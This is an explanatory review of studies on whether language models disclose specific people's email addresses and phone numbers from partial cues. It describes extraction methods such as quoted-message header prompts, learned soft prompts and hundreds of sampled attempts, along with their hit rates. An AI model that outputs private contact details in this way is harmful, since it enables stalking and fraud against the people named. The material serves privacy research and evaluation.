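# What Language Models Reveal About Specific People from Partial Cues

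## What it means for a model to reveal a fact about a person

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from public web pages. Those pages include personal data (any information about an identifiable person) in places such as staff lists, court notices, forum posts and club newsletters. Some of this data can stay in the model after training. A user who types in a name may then get that person's employer or phone number without having seen the page that listed it. Researchers have tested for this since around 2020 but still disagree about how often it happens to people who aren't famous.

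People disagree partly because they treat different events as the same when they look the same on the screen. A fictional example helps distinguish them. Suppose Maria Lindqvist is a dentist in Uppsala, Sweden, with the email address ml4471@example.com. Her sailing club once printed the address in a newsletter, and a crawler copied the newsletter into a model's training data.

### Four routes to a fact about Maria Lindqvist

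Someone who has the newsletter can give the model the exact words that come before the address and let it continue. If the model produces the address, that is verbatim extraction, which is easy to score. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested models from the open Pythia family on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, giving them the text that preceded each one in its original document. The model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, and the usual measure of its size) reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, while the model with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7%.

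Someone who has never seen the newsletter might instead know a partial cue, such as that Maria Lindqvist is a dentist in Uppsala, and ask for her email address in their own words. If the model produces ml4471@example.com because training linked that address to her, it has revealed the address by association. A check for copied passages can miss this. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts a person's name and phone number into a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. Researchers use the term entity-level memorization when a prompt containing some items of a training record, such as the name and the town, leads the model to produce a missing one.

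The model may also get a fact right without having stored any information about Maria. Lindqvist is a Swedish surname, so "Swedish" is a sensible guess at her nationality. This is called attribute inference, and it requires only general patterns. The experiments in *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, include models that were never trained on the test biographies. Given only a name, those models still predicted the person's nationality with well above trivial accuracy.

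Finally, many chatbots can search the web before they answer, so the model only has to find the fact on a page and read it. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's "deep research" feature finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's HTML. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) covers the same kind of risk on a larger scale, where agents (models that run searches and other tools by themselves) piece together scattered public traces of one person.

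Everything that follows is about association, but people often mistake attribute inference for it. Suppose Maria's address had been maria.lindqvist@example.com and the questioner had mentioned the domain. A model that had never seen the newsletter could work out the address from the usual office format, and a tester would record a leak. Her real address is harder to guess, because a model might get the initials "ml" but would still have ten thousand possibilities for the four digits. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models in 32 languages and found that most correct answers came when the prompt already gave away much of the target, which is known as high cue overlap. The models could complete email addresses for people outside the training data as well as for people in it.

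It matters whether a test result reflects a stored fact or a guess. Taking Maria's newsletter out of the training data might remove a stored address, but it wouldn't prevent a guess based on her name. A guess also gives a fraudster little that he couldn't have worked out himself.

Deducing a person's traits or identity from text they wrote is a different problem, because the questioner starts with the writing and wants to learn about its writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from 338 Hacker News profiles and had web-searching agents try to identify the users. The agents correctly identified 67% of them, a result that depended on interpreting clues and searching well.

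### Tokens, probabilities and answers

Models handle text as tokens, each of which may be a character, a word or part of a word (Brown, Lee and colleagues, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, 2022). Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Other methods draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answer varies from run to run.

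A tester doesn't have to wait for the model to print the address. If $p$ is the prompt and the answer $s$ consists of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_r$, the log-likelihood of the answer is

$$\log P(s \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \log P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

To compute an answer's log-probability, we feed the model the prompt and look up the probability of the answer's first token. We then append that token to the prompt, look up the probability of the second, and so on, and sum the logarithms of these probabilities. The result is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable.

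Suppose a model is asked for Maria's email address, ml4471@example.com, and in turn gives "ml" a probability of 0.05, "44" 0.01, "71" 0.6 and "@example.com" 0.9. The product of these probabilities is 0.00027, which has a natural logarithm of about −8.2. For the false address ml4438@example.com, the probabilities are the same except that "38" gets 0.004 where "71" got 0.6, so the log-likelihood falls to about −13.2. The model gives the true address 150 times the probability of the false one, and nothing about the name Lindqvist favours 71 over 38. Yet greedy decoding would never print the true address, because another token is more likely than "ml" at the first step. Two teams testing the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it retains Maria's address if one counted printed answers and the other compared log-likelihoods.

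The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the long stage, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of the text in the big web collection. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses a smaller, chosen set of text, such as the sample conversations that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Mireshghallah and Li worry more about memorization in fine-tuning, because developers pass a small dataset through the model many times. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on its own correspondence, that would be a bigger risk to Maria than the sailing club.

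### How researchers came to separate recall from association

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that large models can memorize some individual documents even when, on average, they predict new text nearly as well as their training text. Around 2020 many people in the field assumed that these models did not memorize individual documents to any serious degree, because they trained on huge datasets for few passes and because similar performance on new and training text normally indicates that a network has learned general patterns. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective rewards memorization, since a model could satisfy it perfectly by storing which token comes next for every passage in the data.

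"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from pages linked on Reddit. The researchers generated 600,000 passages from the model, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of unrelated web text. They then looked for passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. One test compared GPT-2's probabilities with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. A string that compresses badly but that the model predicts with confidence, such as a long random identifier, probably comes from the training data. The researchers examined 1,800 candidates by hand, OpenAI checked them against the original dataset, and 604 were confirmed as memorized. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals.

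That settled whether models can emit personal data, but not whether anyone can extract the data of a person they have picked out. Carlini and colleagues were explicit that they had not targeted particular people. They had found 273 memorized passages by prompting with short snippets of web text, and none came back reliably when they used the same snippet again. Nearly all came back when they supplied all the text leading up to the memorized part. So a model may contain Maria's address and output it when prompted with the newsletter's own wording, but not when prompted with her name.

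Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tried to get a model to reveal the medical conditions of particular people, and mostly failed. They used notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from which the curators had removed the patients' names. The team inserted made-up names and trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks in a sentence, on the notes. For each of 27,906 patients, they gave the model the sentence "[name] is a patient with ___" and used it to rank possible conditions by how well each fitted the blank.

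They scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one they don't have; 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On diagnosis codes, the standard model reached 0.614, while ranking conditions by how common they were, in the same order for every patient, reached 0.926. Adding the patient's name to the start of every sentence in the notes before training barely raised the model's score, to 0.616. In their most favourable set-up, they trained the model only on sentences pairing names with conditions. It still reached only 0.784 on a second list of conditions, compared with 0.933 for the frequency ranking.

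In a further test from the same work, the team trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition to predict whether the two belonged together. It scored 0.917, but the score rose to 0.932 when they removed the patient's name from the input. The classifier had been picking up which conditions are common. Without the second score, one could easily have reported the opposite result, that the model was leaking diagnoses.

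Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that this failure may not generalize far. Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's last name, so the model had little chance to learn the link. Their methods were also simple, and they expected models that generate text, such as GPT-2, to be more prone to memorize. Despite the failure, they advised against releasing a model trained on notes containing real names.

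Huang, Shao and Chang draw a distinction in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) that explains much of the disagreement between these two results. They call it memorization when text from the training data gets the model to reveal a fact, and association when a prompt that an attacker wrote without access to that data does so.

### A target and no training text

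A stalker knows Maria's name, and perhaps the clinic where she works, and wants to find out where she lives. A fraudster wants her email address and a few true details so that he can send a convincing fake message from her bank or answer the security questions on her accounts. Neither of them has the sailing club's newsletter, and if they did, they could read the address there without using a model. A high rate of verbatim extraction therefore doesn't help them, because they need a model that reveals her details when prompted with her name.

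Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers worry too much about what models memorize. They sorted 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning and found that 48.4% were about leakage of training data, while only 0.2% were about gathering scattered public facts, which they connect with stalking, impersonation and account theft. They are probably right about facts that are still online, since a search agent will usually find those sooner. But their argument is mainly about word-for-word copying of pretraining text, and it doesn't cover deleted pages. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced material that the owners had since taken off the web. If the sailing club deletes its newsletter at Maria's request, search engines will eventually drop it, but existing copies of the model will not change.

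Brown and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to argue that repeating a public fact can do harm. Under this idea, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one of these can make sharing the same fact a violation. Maria gave her address to the club so that other members could reach her about races. A model that gives it to an angry former patient changes both the recipient and the terms. The fact that information is public is also poor evidence that its subject agreed to share it, since some text is put online against the subject's will, as when somebody posts another person's details to invite harassment.

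A model can also make a true detail false by putting it in a new setting. In one of the GPT-2 samples, a news story about a real murder named as the killer someone who was a victim of a nightclub shooting three years after the murder. In November 2026, *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) described a more ordinary case, in which a man kept getting calls and messages from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his real number as theirs. It makes no difference to the man whether the chatbots took his number from a web page or from their training, but correcting a web page would help only in the first case.

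## Testing recall with a name or a few known facts

To find out whether a model links Maria Lindqvist's name to her email address, a tester has to know that both were in the training data. The companies behind the leading models don't publish that data, so most of this research has used a few open models and a single collection of emails.

Most of the models come from EleutherAI, a research group that trained them on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They date from 2021 and 2022, are small by today's standards, and only continue text because they weren't trained to chat. Their hit rates should not be taken as estimates for a current chatbot. The Pile contains the Enron Corpus, over 600,000 emails from 158 employees of the energy company Enron, written before it collapsed. The emails include the names, addresses and phone numbers of thousands of people outside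 the company. Researchers still use the corpus. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), for example, takes its test addresses from it.

### From a corpus of emails to a hit rate

In 2022, Huang and colleagues developed a procedure that later teams have mostly copied. They collected addresses from the Enron emails and looked up each owner's name in a separate database. They excluded enron.com addresses, which followed a fixed pattern of first name and surname that a model could complete without having stored any of them. They also excluded domains (the part after the @) that appeared fewer than three times, because some prompts needed other addresses at the same domain as examples. This left 3,238 pairs of a name and an address.

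For each pair, they wrote a prompt containing the name, had the model generate 100 tokens with greedy decoding, and took the first email address in the output. That address counted as a hit only if it matched the true one exactly. If the model wrote a colleague's address first and the right one second, the result was a miss. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by 3,238.

Checking each answer against the corpus is essential. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model given a request to email somebody to complete will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not that address exists. With one of the prompts Huang and colleagues used, the largest model produced an address for all 3,238 names, and 40 were correct.

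They also put their distinction between memorization and association into exact terms:

- A model has memorized a fact $x$ if some sequence $p$ in its training data leads it to produce $x$ under greedy decoding.
- A model can associate $x$ with its owner if some prompt $p$, usually containing the owner's name, leads it to produce $x$ under greedy decoding, and an attacker without access to the training data designed $p$.

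Both definitions require only that some suitable prompt exists. One successful prompt is therefore enough to show that a definition is met for a given person, but failed prompts are weak evidence that it isn't, because the tester has tried only a few of the endless possible wordings. Greedy decoding narrows the definitions further because it misses answers that would appear only with random sampling.

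### What a name alone brought up

Huang and colleagues tested three models from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters. When given the 200 tokens that came before each address in the corpus, it produced 285 addresses correctly, or 8.80%. With 50 tokens, the rate was 5.47%.

When the prompt gave only a name, the results depended almost entirely on the wording. An ordinary English sentence asking for the person's email address and a form-like prompt with labels for name and email each got one hit in 3,238 (0.03%). A third prompt imitated the way mail programs write a sender, with the name followed by the address in brackets, and got no hits. Adding the line that marks a quoted message to the start of that prompt produced 40 hits (1.24%).

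The extra line contains nothing about the person. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was mostly continuing a familiar string, because a model that connected names with addresses should have done about equally well with and without that line. They also admitted that the fourth wording broke their definition of association, since they had found it by looking at the training data. That judgment may be too strict, as anyone who used email in those years had seen such headers. But on a strict reading, the rate for association with the domain unknown is 0.03%, and the better-known 1.24% is the rate a well-informed attacker could achieve.

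Most of the 40 hits were not luck. Huang and colleagues ran the fourth wording on the same number of people whose addresses were in the Enron database but not in the training corpus, and the success rate fell to 0.19%. When they gave the model the domain and five example addresses from it, the model got 37.06% right, though a simple rule for building addresses from names did better.

A model can have memorised many addresses even if it rarely gives the right one for a named person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes prompting GPT-J, a later EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were all empty. The output contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, averaged over three runs. A spammer could use any of these, but someone looking for Maria's address might not find it among them, or might not recognise it if it was there.

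### Larger models and the Association Easiness Score

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with five EleutherAI models of up to 20 billion parameters. They used 3,294 names with email addresses and about 3,100 with phone numbers. With the quoted-message header, the smallest model got 7 email addresses right and the largest got 109, or 3.31%. The best result for phone numbers was 25 correct, or 0.81%. People often round these figures to "3% of emails and 1% of phone numbers".

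The rounded figures come from different kinds of prompts. The email prompt used the header that Huang and colleagues found in the training data, whereas the phone prompt used an everyday phrase about calling someone. When an ordinary sentence asked for the email address, the 20-billion-parameter model got one right out of 3,294. With the matching sentence about phone numbers, it got 14 right. Someone who knew nothing about the corpus would have found more phone numbers than email addresses, although Shao and colleagues consider phone numbers the harder target.

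They also disagreed with the earlier paper's reading of the header prompt, even though three of the four had written that paper. Only 40 of the 109 correct addresses appeared in the training data in the exact form of header, name and address that the prompt would produce. They counted the other 69 as association, and suggested that the header works because it indicates what should come next. This is plausible, but they checked only for that exact form, so they would also have counted an address as association if the training data contained it with the name under a slightly different header.

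To predict which pairs a model will connect, Shao and colleagues devised the Association Easiness Score. It rests on the idea that two items are easier to link if they appear together often and close to each other:

$$\mathrm{AES}(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, f\big(D_{i-1} < d(x,y) \le D_i\big)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the number of characters between the starts of the two items. The function $f$ counts the places in the training data where that distance falls between $D_{i-1}$ and $D_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight for that band. The weights are 1 for distances up to 10 characters, 0.5 for 10 to 20, 0.25 for 20 to 50, 0.125 for 50 to 100 and 0.05 for 100 to 200. Pairs more than 200 characters apart are not counted.

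Suppose the name and phone number of someone in Maria's sailing club appear within 10 characters of each other three times, at 20 to 50 characters four times, and at 100 to 200 characters ten times. The score is

$$3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 0.05 = 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5.$$

The ten distant mentions together add half as much as a single close one. Because the distance is measured from the start of the name to the start of the address, only people with short names can reach the top band. "Maria Lindqvist" has 15 characters, so if the newsletter printed her name, a comma, a space and her address, the distance would be 17 and the mention would add only 0.5.

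Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the score, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many mentions. The kind of fact mattered more. At a score of about 10, the 6-billion-parameter model got over 30% of encyclopedic facts right, such as which country a town is in, but under 5% of email addresses. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because encyclopedic answers are usually a single token, whereas the model has to get every token of an address right, and because emails are messier text than Wikipedia.

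The score has had only a weak test on personal data. On the encyclopedic facts, it predicted accuracy much better than a plain count of how often the two items occurred anywhere. On the Enron emails, the score and the count did about equally well because an address there nearly always appears beside its owner's name. This makes it hard to separate the effect of closeness from that of repetition in the Enron results.

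### Missing items and learned prompts

A questioner may know more than a name. *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) defines entity-level memorization for a training text $s$ that contains a set $M$ of items. Let $N$ be a subset of $M$ that is enough to tell $s$ apart from every other text in the corpus. The model has memorized $s$ at the entity level if a prompt containing the items in $N$ leads it to produce output that includes an expected item $E$, where $E$ is in $M$ but not in $N$. For example, suppose only one training text, a newsletter article, mentions Maria, Uppsala and a certain regatta, and it also gives the regatta's date. A model that supplied the date when prompted with those three items would meet the definition.

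Zhou and colleagues applied this to the Enron emails, which have a date, a sender, a recipient and some content. Each prompt gave some of these details and asked for a missing one. They excluded every email where the prompt already contained the answer.

The researchers also tested learned, or "soft," prompts. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt is a set of such lists that doesn't have to correspond to any words. The tester places it before the ordinary prompt and uses examples with known answers to adjust its numbers until the right answers become as probable as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The tester then puts the same learned prompt before questions about other records. On GPT-J, the best version produced the missing item in 9.04% of cases, about three times the rate for handwritten prompts.

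Zhou and colleagues tested whether the learned prompt could have picked up the answers, or at least their pattern, from the examples without the model having stored anything. They used the same procedure on two models of similar size from Meta. The training data of OPT-6.7B included parts of the Pile but not the Enron emails, and the published description of Llama-7B doesn't mention them. Neither model scored above 0.4%. This is good evidence that GPT-J's correct answers depended on having seen the emails, but it isn't conclusive, because the Meta models differ from GPT-J in many other ways. The Hubble models later allowed a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether they saw the records.

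In a second check, they shuffled the examples so that every answer belonged to the wrong email. With a prompt learned from these false pairings, GPT-J still got up to 5.7% of answers right. Since the examples contained no true pairings, the prompt must have been steering the model towards the right kind of text. The rate was also far higher for sets of items that recurred in the corpus, reaching 61.2% for some that appeared more than 200 times.

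The meaning of a correct answer depends on which item was missing. If it was the recipient, a model trained on the corpus might answer correctly by naming the person the sender wrote to most often. The model would then have learned something about two people without having stored that particular email. *EL-MIA* (2025) extends the entity-level approach to membership inference, in which the tester tries to determine whether a particular item was in the training data.

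Learned prompts are of little use to stalkers and fraudsters, who would need the model's parameters and usually some genuine records as well. A developer has both, and a learned prompt is a more demanding test of how much its model could reveal than any handful of sentences.

### Testing for one's own data

Maria has no access to the training data or the parameters, but she knows her own details. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses these details to test the model. She enters her name, email address, phone number and postal address. The tool writes prompts that contain all but one of these, sends them to the model in several wordings and checks whether the model returns the missing detail.

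If the model's software gives access to probabilities, the tool can also compute the likelihood of the missing detail, as described in the previous section. Kim and colleagues call a detail linkable if it is more probable given the person's other details than without them. They compared the probability of each person's true detail with that of the same kind of detail from someone chosen at random. They tested OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and postal address they had found together in the Pile. They also tested it on further sets of people with known relatives or universities. The true detail was more probable on average than the random one for every type of detail, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for universities.

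This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because Maria's email address may contain part of her name, and a random person's address almost certainly doesn't. Even a model that had never seen either address would rate hers as more likely. The results on extra cues are more informative. Adding a phone number to a prompt that already included a name increased exact matches for email addresses about fivefold, and adding another detail more than doubled the matches for phone numbers. Someone who already has part of Maria's file can therefore more easily get the rest.

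Kim and colleagues also tried learned prompts. For phone numbers, exact matches rose from 0.0047% with five handwritten wordings to about 1.3% with a prompt learned from 128 other people's data. As a share of people, the first figure would be less than one in 10,000, so the two percentages may have different denominators, and the size of the increase is unclear. A prompt learned from only 16 people's data reached 0.12%.

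The rates may also be too low because some of the 10,000 people may have come from documents that OPT was not trained on. Kim and colleagues treated the whole Pile as part of OPT's training data, but Zhou and colleagues point out that Meta used only part of it and left out the Enron emails.

Very small likelihoods can still matter for a service with many users. Suppose the chance of producing a certain phone number is 0.01% per attempt, and 0.01% of 100 million users (10,000 people) try ten times each. That makes 100,000 attempts and about 10 successes. The main text of *ProPILE* gives 100, but its footnote has the correct figure. Kim and colleagues measure this kind of risk with $\gamma_{<k}$, the share of people whose missing detail has a likelihood above $1/k$ and can therefore be expected to appear within about $k$ attempts.

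If Maria runs such a test and gets nothing back, she learns only that those wordings failed on that day. She also has to type her details into the service she was worried about. Anyone else who had most of her details could use the same tool, so Kim and colleagues propose requiring users to prove who they are first.

### One try or several hundred

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on most of these methods, using GPT-J. They first cleaned the Enron test set that Huang and colleagues had released. It contained 3,333 people but only 404 email domains, and 30 of those domains covered almost 45% of the people. Addresses shown to the model as examples could therefore reveal the target's domain. Nakka and colleagues kept one person per domain and removed unclear names. They set aside 64 people as examples and tested the other 308.

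With one greedy attempt per person, the rate ranged from 1.0% when the prompt was the last 5 tokens before the address in the corpus to 21.4% when it was the last 150. When the prompt gave only a name, the four wordings from 2022 scored between 0.3% and 3.9%, and the quoted-message header was again the best. Shao and colleagues got 2.06% with the same header and model, so the difference probably comes largely from which people were tested. The 3.9% is 12 of 308 people, and each person changes the rate by about a third of a percentage point.

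Nakka and colleagues then gave the model hundreds of attempts per person, either by sampling at random or by varying the prompt, and counted a person as a hit if any attempt was right. The table shows these results next to those of the best single attempt in each series. The email rate for names alone starts at 2.6% here instead of 3.9% because random sampling does worse than greedy decoding on a single attempt.

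| What the prompt contained | Attempts per person (email) | Email: best single attempt | Email: any attempt | Phone: best single attempt | Phone: any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The name, and other people's names with their details | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| The name, and text that preceded someone else's details | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
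| The text that preceded the person's own details | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

In a longer 2024 version of the paper, Nakka and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile. With names alone, 256 attempts raised the recovery rate for email addresses from 2.6% to 10.1%. After they fine-tuned GPT-J on the Enron emails for two passes, names alone recovered 58.1% of the addresses within 256 attempts.

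Simple probability explains why more attempts help. If a model produces an answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

In the previous section, the model gave Maria's address a probability of 0.00027, and greedy decoding would never have printed it. If the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, 256 attempts have a 6.7% chance of producing the address, and about 2,600 attempts have a 50% chance. A tester can calculate these chances without making the attempts, because a single pass through the model gives the address's probability, $q$. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) bases a definition on this, requiring a tester to state both the number of attempts and the probability that at least one succeeds. Most evaluations have still used greedy decoding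 or a single attempt, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes.

Given enough attempts, a model will produce any string to which it gives some probability, so a recall test needs a reasonable limit on attempts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calculates that, in one case, generating a passage at a thousand attempts per second would take almost seven times the age of the universe. It proposes calling a text extractable only if there is evidence that the model memorized it and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

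Many attempts also produce many wrong answers. After 256 tries, a fraudster may have dozens of possible addresses for Maria, and the 14.0% is the share of people whose correct address appeared anywhere in the list. Nakka and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates by probability or checking them by hand. A fraudster can easily check email addresses by writing to all of them and seeing which messages bounce, but a stalker would find a long list of home addresses much harder to check.

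GPT-J's email rate for named people went from 0.3% to 14.0% with no change to the model. More wordings or attempts could only have increased the number of people with at least one hit, so each rate is a lower bound on what the model can produce for one group of people and one way of asking. Lucky guesses also count as hits, so the share of emails the model has stored could be lower than the rate.

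The phone number results give some idea of how much guessing there may have been. With names alone, 256 attempts produced correct phone numbers for two of 436 people, up from one. Nakka and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to strict matching and partly to the fact that no part of a phone number can be inferred from its owner's name, whereas part of an email address often can. Luo and colleagues go further and argue that such leakage becomes rare once testers control for what the prompt already reveals.

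## Telling recall from guessing

More than half of the email addresses that Huang and colleagues took from the Enron emails follow an obvious pattern, such as the owner's first initial and surname. To tell how many of a model's correct answers came from memory, a tester needs to know how many it would have guessed correctly.

### Guessing without a model

Huang and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that guesses email addresses. They listed 28 ways of building the part before the @ from a name. Given only a person's name and a domain, the program joins the first initial to the surname. If it also has other addresses at the domain, it uses the most common pattern among them that fits the name. Given five addresses of Maria Lindqvist's colleagues, most of them in the form firstname.surname, it would guess maria.lindqvist.

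The program cannot draw on memorized Enron emails, yet with five examples it got 46.85% of the addresses right, compared with 37.06% for the largest model. With no examples, the program got 15.75% right, the largest model 11.77%, and the middle-sized model 16.55%.

Two further figures suggest that the model remembered few of the addresses and guessed the others. Of the 1,200 addresses that the largest model got right with five examples, only 17 fit none of the 28 patterns. The 1,200 were also about as common in the training data as the test set as a whole, with a median of 7 appearances compared with 6. When the prompt was the quoted-message header and a name, the median for correct answers was 20.5, as one would expect if those answers came from memory.

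That also fits the drop in the header prompt's accuracy from 1.24% to 0.19% on addresses absent from training, or from 40 correct answers to about six. The model may not have stored all of the other 34, though. Since 36 of the 40 fit a standard pattern, in some cases it may have learned only which domain goes with the name and worked out the rest. That would still leak information, since the domain often reveals a person's employer. Addresses absent from training may also be harder to guess because their domains rarely occur there either.

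### How much the prompt gives away

A list of naming patterns misses other kinds of help. The text before an address may mention the firm, or contain a second address that differs by one letter. Luo and colleagues therefore measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. If $p$ is the prompt and $s$ the true answer, the cue overlap is

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}.$$

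Here $\nu$ converts text to lowercase and removes everything except letters and digits. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two texts share, and $|\nu(s)|$ is the length of the answer after this conversion. At an overlap of 1, a model could copy the whole answer from the prompt.

The overlap calculation depends on the type of data. For phone numbers, it counts only digits. For email addresses, it ignores the ending (such as ".com"), scores the parts before and after the @ separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by length.

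Suppose the prompt is "The email of Maria Lindqvist is". If her address is maria.lindqvist@example.com, all 14 letters before the @ appear in the prompt in one run, so that part scores 1. The longest piece of "example" in the prompt is a single letter, so the domain scores 1/7. The overlap is

$$\frac{14 \times 1 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{7}}{21} = \frac{15}{21} \approx 0.71.$$

The overlap rises to 1 if the prompt also mentions that she works for a firm called Example. For ml4471@example.com, each part shares only one letter with the original prompt, so the overlap is 2/13, or about 0.15.

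Luo and colleagues then compute the hit rate for only those targets whose overlap is below some threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{HR}(\tau)=\Pr\big[\,\hat{s}(p)\ \text{contains}\ s \;\big|\; c(s,p)<\tau\,\big],$$

where $\hat{s}(p)$ is the model's output. HR(0.5), for example, leaves out everyone for whom the prompt gives away half of the answer or more.

### Results in 32 languages

The team applied this measure to three multilingual mGPT models. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the team could check whether a given address was in the data. They searched mC4 for places where a name, an email address and a phone number occur close together, and kept about 49,000 cases in which the name clearly belonged to the address. To test verbatim extraction, they gave the models the 100 tokens before each target. To test association, they used six short prompts containing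 the person's name, three of which also included the phone number when the target was the email address, or the other way round. Decoding was greedy and stopped after 15 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Emails right, given the preceding text | Mean overlap: hits / misses | Phones right, given the preceding text | Mean overlap: hits / misses | Emails right, given a short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
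| 560 million | 0.23% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.89 / 0.18 | 0.06% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.19% | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.04% |
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.06% |

The models mostly completed addresses that the preceding text had nearly spelled out. For targets whose overlap with that text was below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

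The last column gives the share of prompts answered correctly, so 0.06% for the largest model is 172 correct answers from about 290,000 attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ had an average overlap of 0.95 with the prompt. A model that always answers with the person's name and "@gmail.com" will sometimes be right. The model also gave only three of the 172 answers when prompted with the text that preceded the address in training, although that text should have made a stored address easier to produce. The few phone numbers produced were all in Russian, and their digits also appeared in the email address in the prompt.

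The best evidence in the paper comes from people whose addresses were not in the training data. The team collected 16,826 further cases in the same way and removed every address that occurred in the training set. At each overlap threshold, the hit rate for these unseen addresses was almost the same as for the seen ones. If the models had stored many of the addresses, they should have done better on the seen ones. Log-likelihoods were also similar for the two groups, so comparing probabilities instead of printed answers doesn't separate recall from guessing either.

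Luo and colleagues conclude that cues in the prompt explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does, and that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated the risk to privacy.

### How far that conclusion reaches

The case is strong for the mGPT models but much weaker for language models in general. The largest of the three has 13 billion parameters and follows the design of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Verbatim hits on email addresses rose almost fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, and the study does not show where that rise would stop. The team also did not separate addresses that occur once in mC4 from those that occur hundreds of times. If most of the sampled addresses were rare, the average could hide substantial recall of the common ones, and Huang and colleagues did find recall among common addresses.

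Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, where the difference was smaller. The mean overlap for verbatim extraction was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Short prompts produced 28 hits, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. In the 2022 experiment, four of the 40 Enron addresses recovered with the quoted-message header fit none of the 28 patterns, which makes them hard to explain as guesses. Huang and colleagues give the example of a surname followed by the digit 3. The prompt contained nothing about the person except the name, so it is hard to see how the model could have worked out the digit. These four are probably cases of recall, though they are very few out of 3,238 people.

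A cutoff on overlap also discards some real memories. If a prompt names both Maria and her employer, Example, the overlap of ml4471@example.com rises to 8/13, or 0.62, because the whole domain is in the prompt. A cutoff of 0.5 then removes her from the count, even though the four digits are as hard to guess as before. A model may also have memorized maria.lindqvist@example.com because it appeared a thousand times in the training data, and the overlap measure cannot distinguish that from a guess. The limit of 15 tokens probably discards more real memories, since a string of random letters and digits tends to break into more tokens than a name does.

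The filter can also count a guess as a memory. "Swedish" shares only the letters "is" with "Maria Lindqvist", an overlap of 0.29, so a correct guess at her nationality would pass. Cue overlap works reasonably well for email addresses and phone numbers, because the prompt usually contains what makes them guessable, but it works poorly for nationality, occupation or religion.

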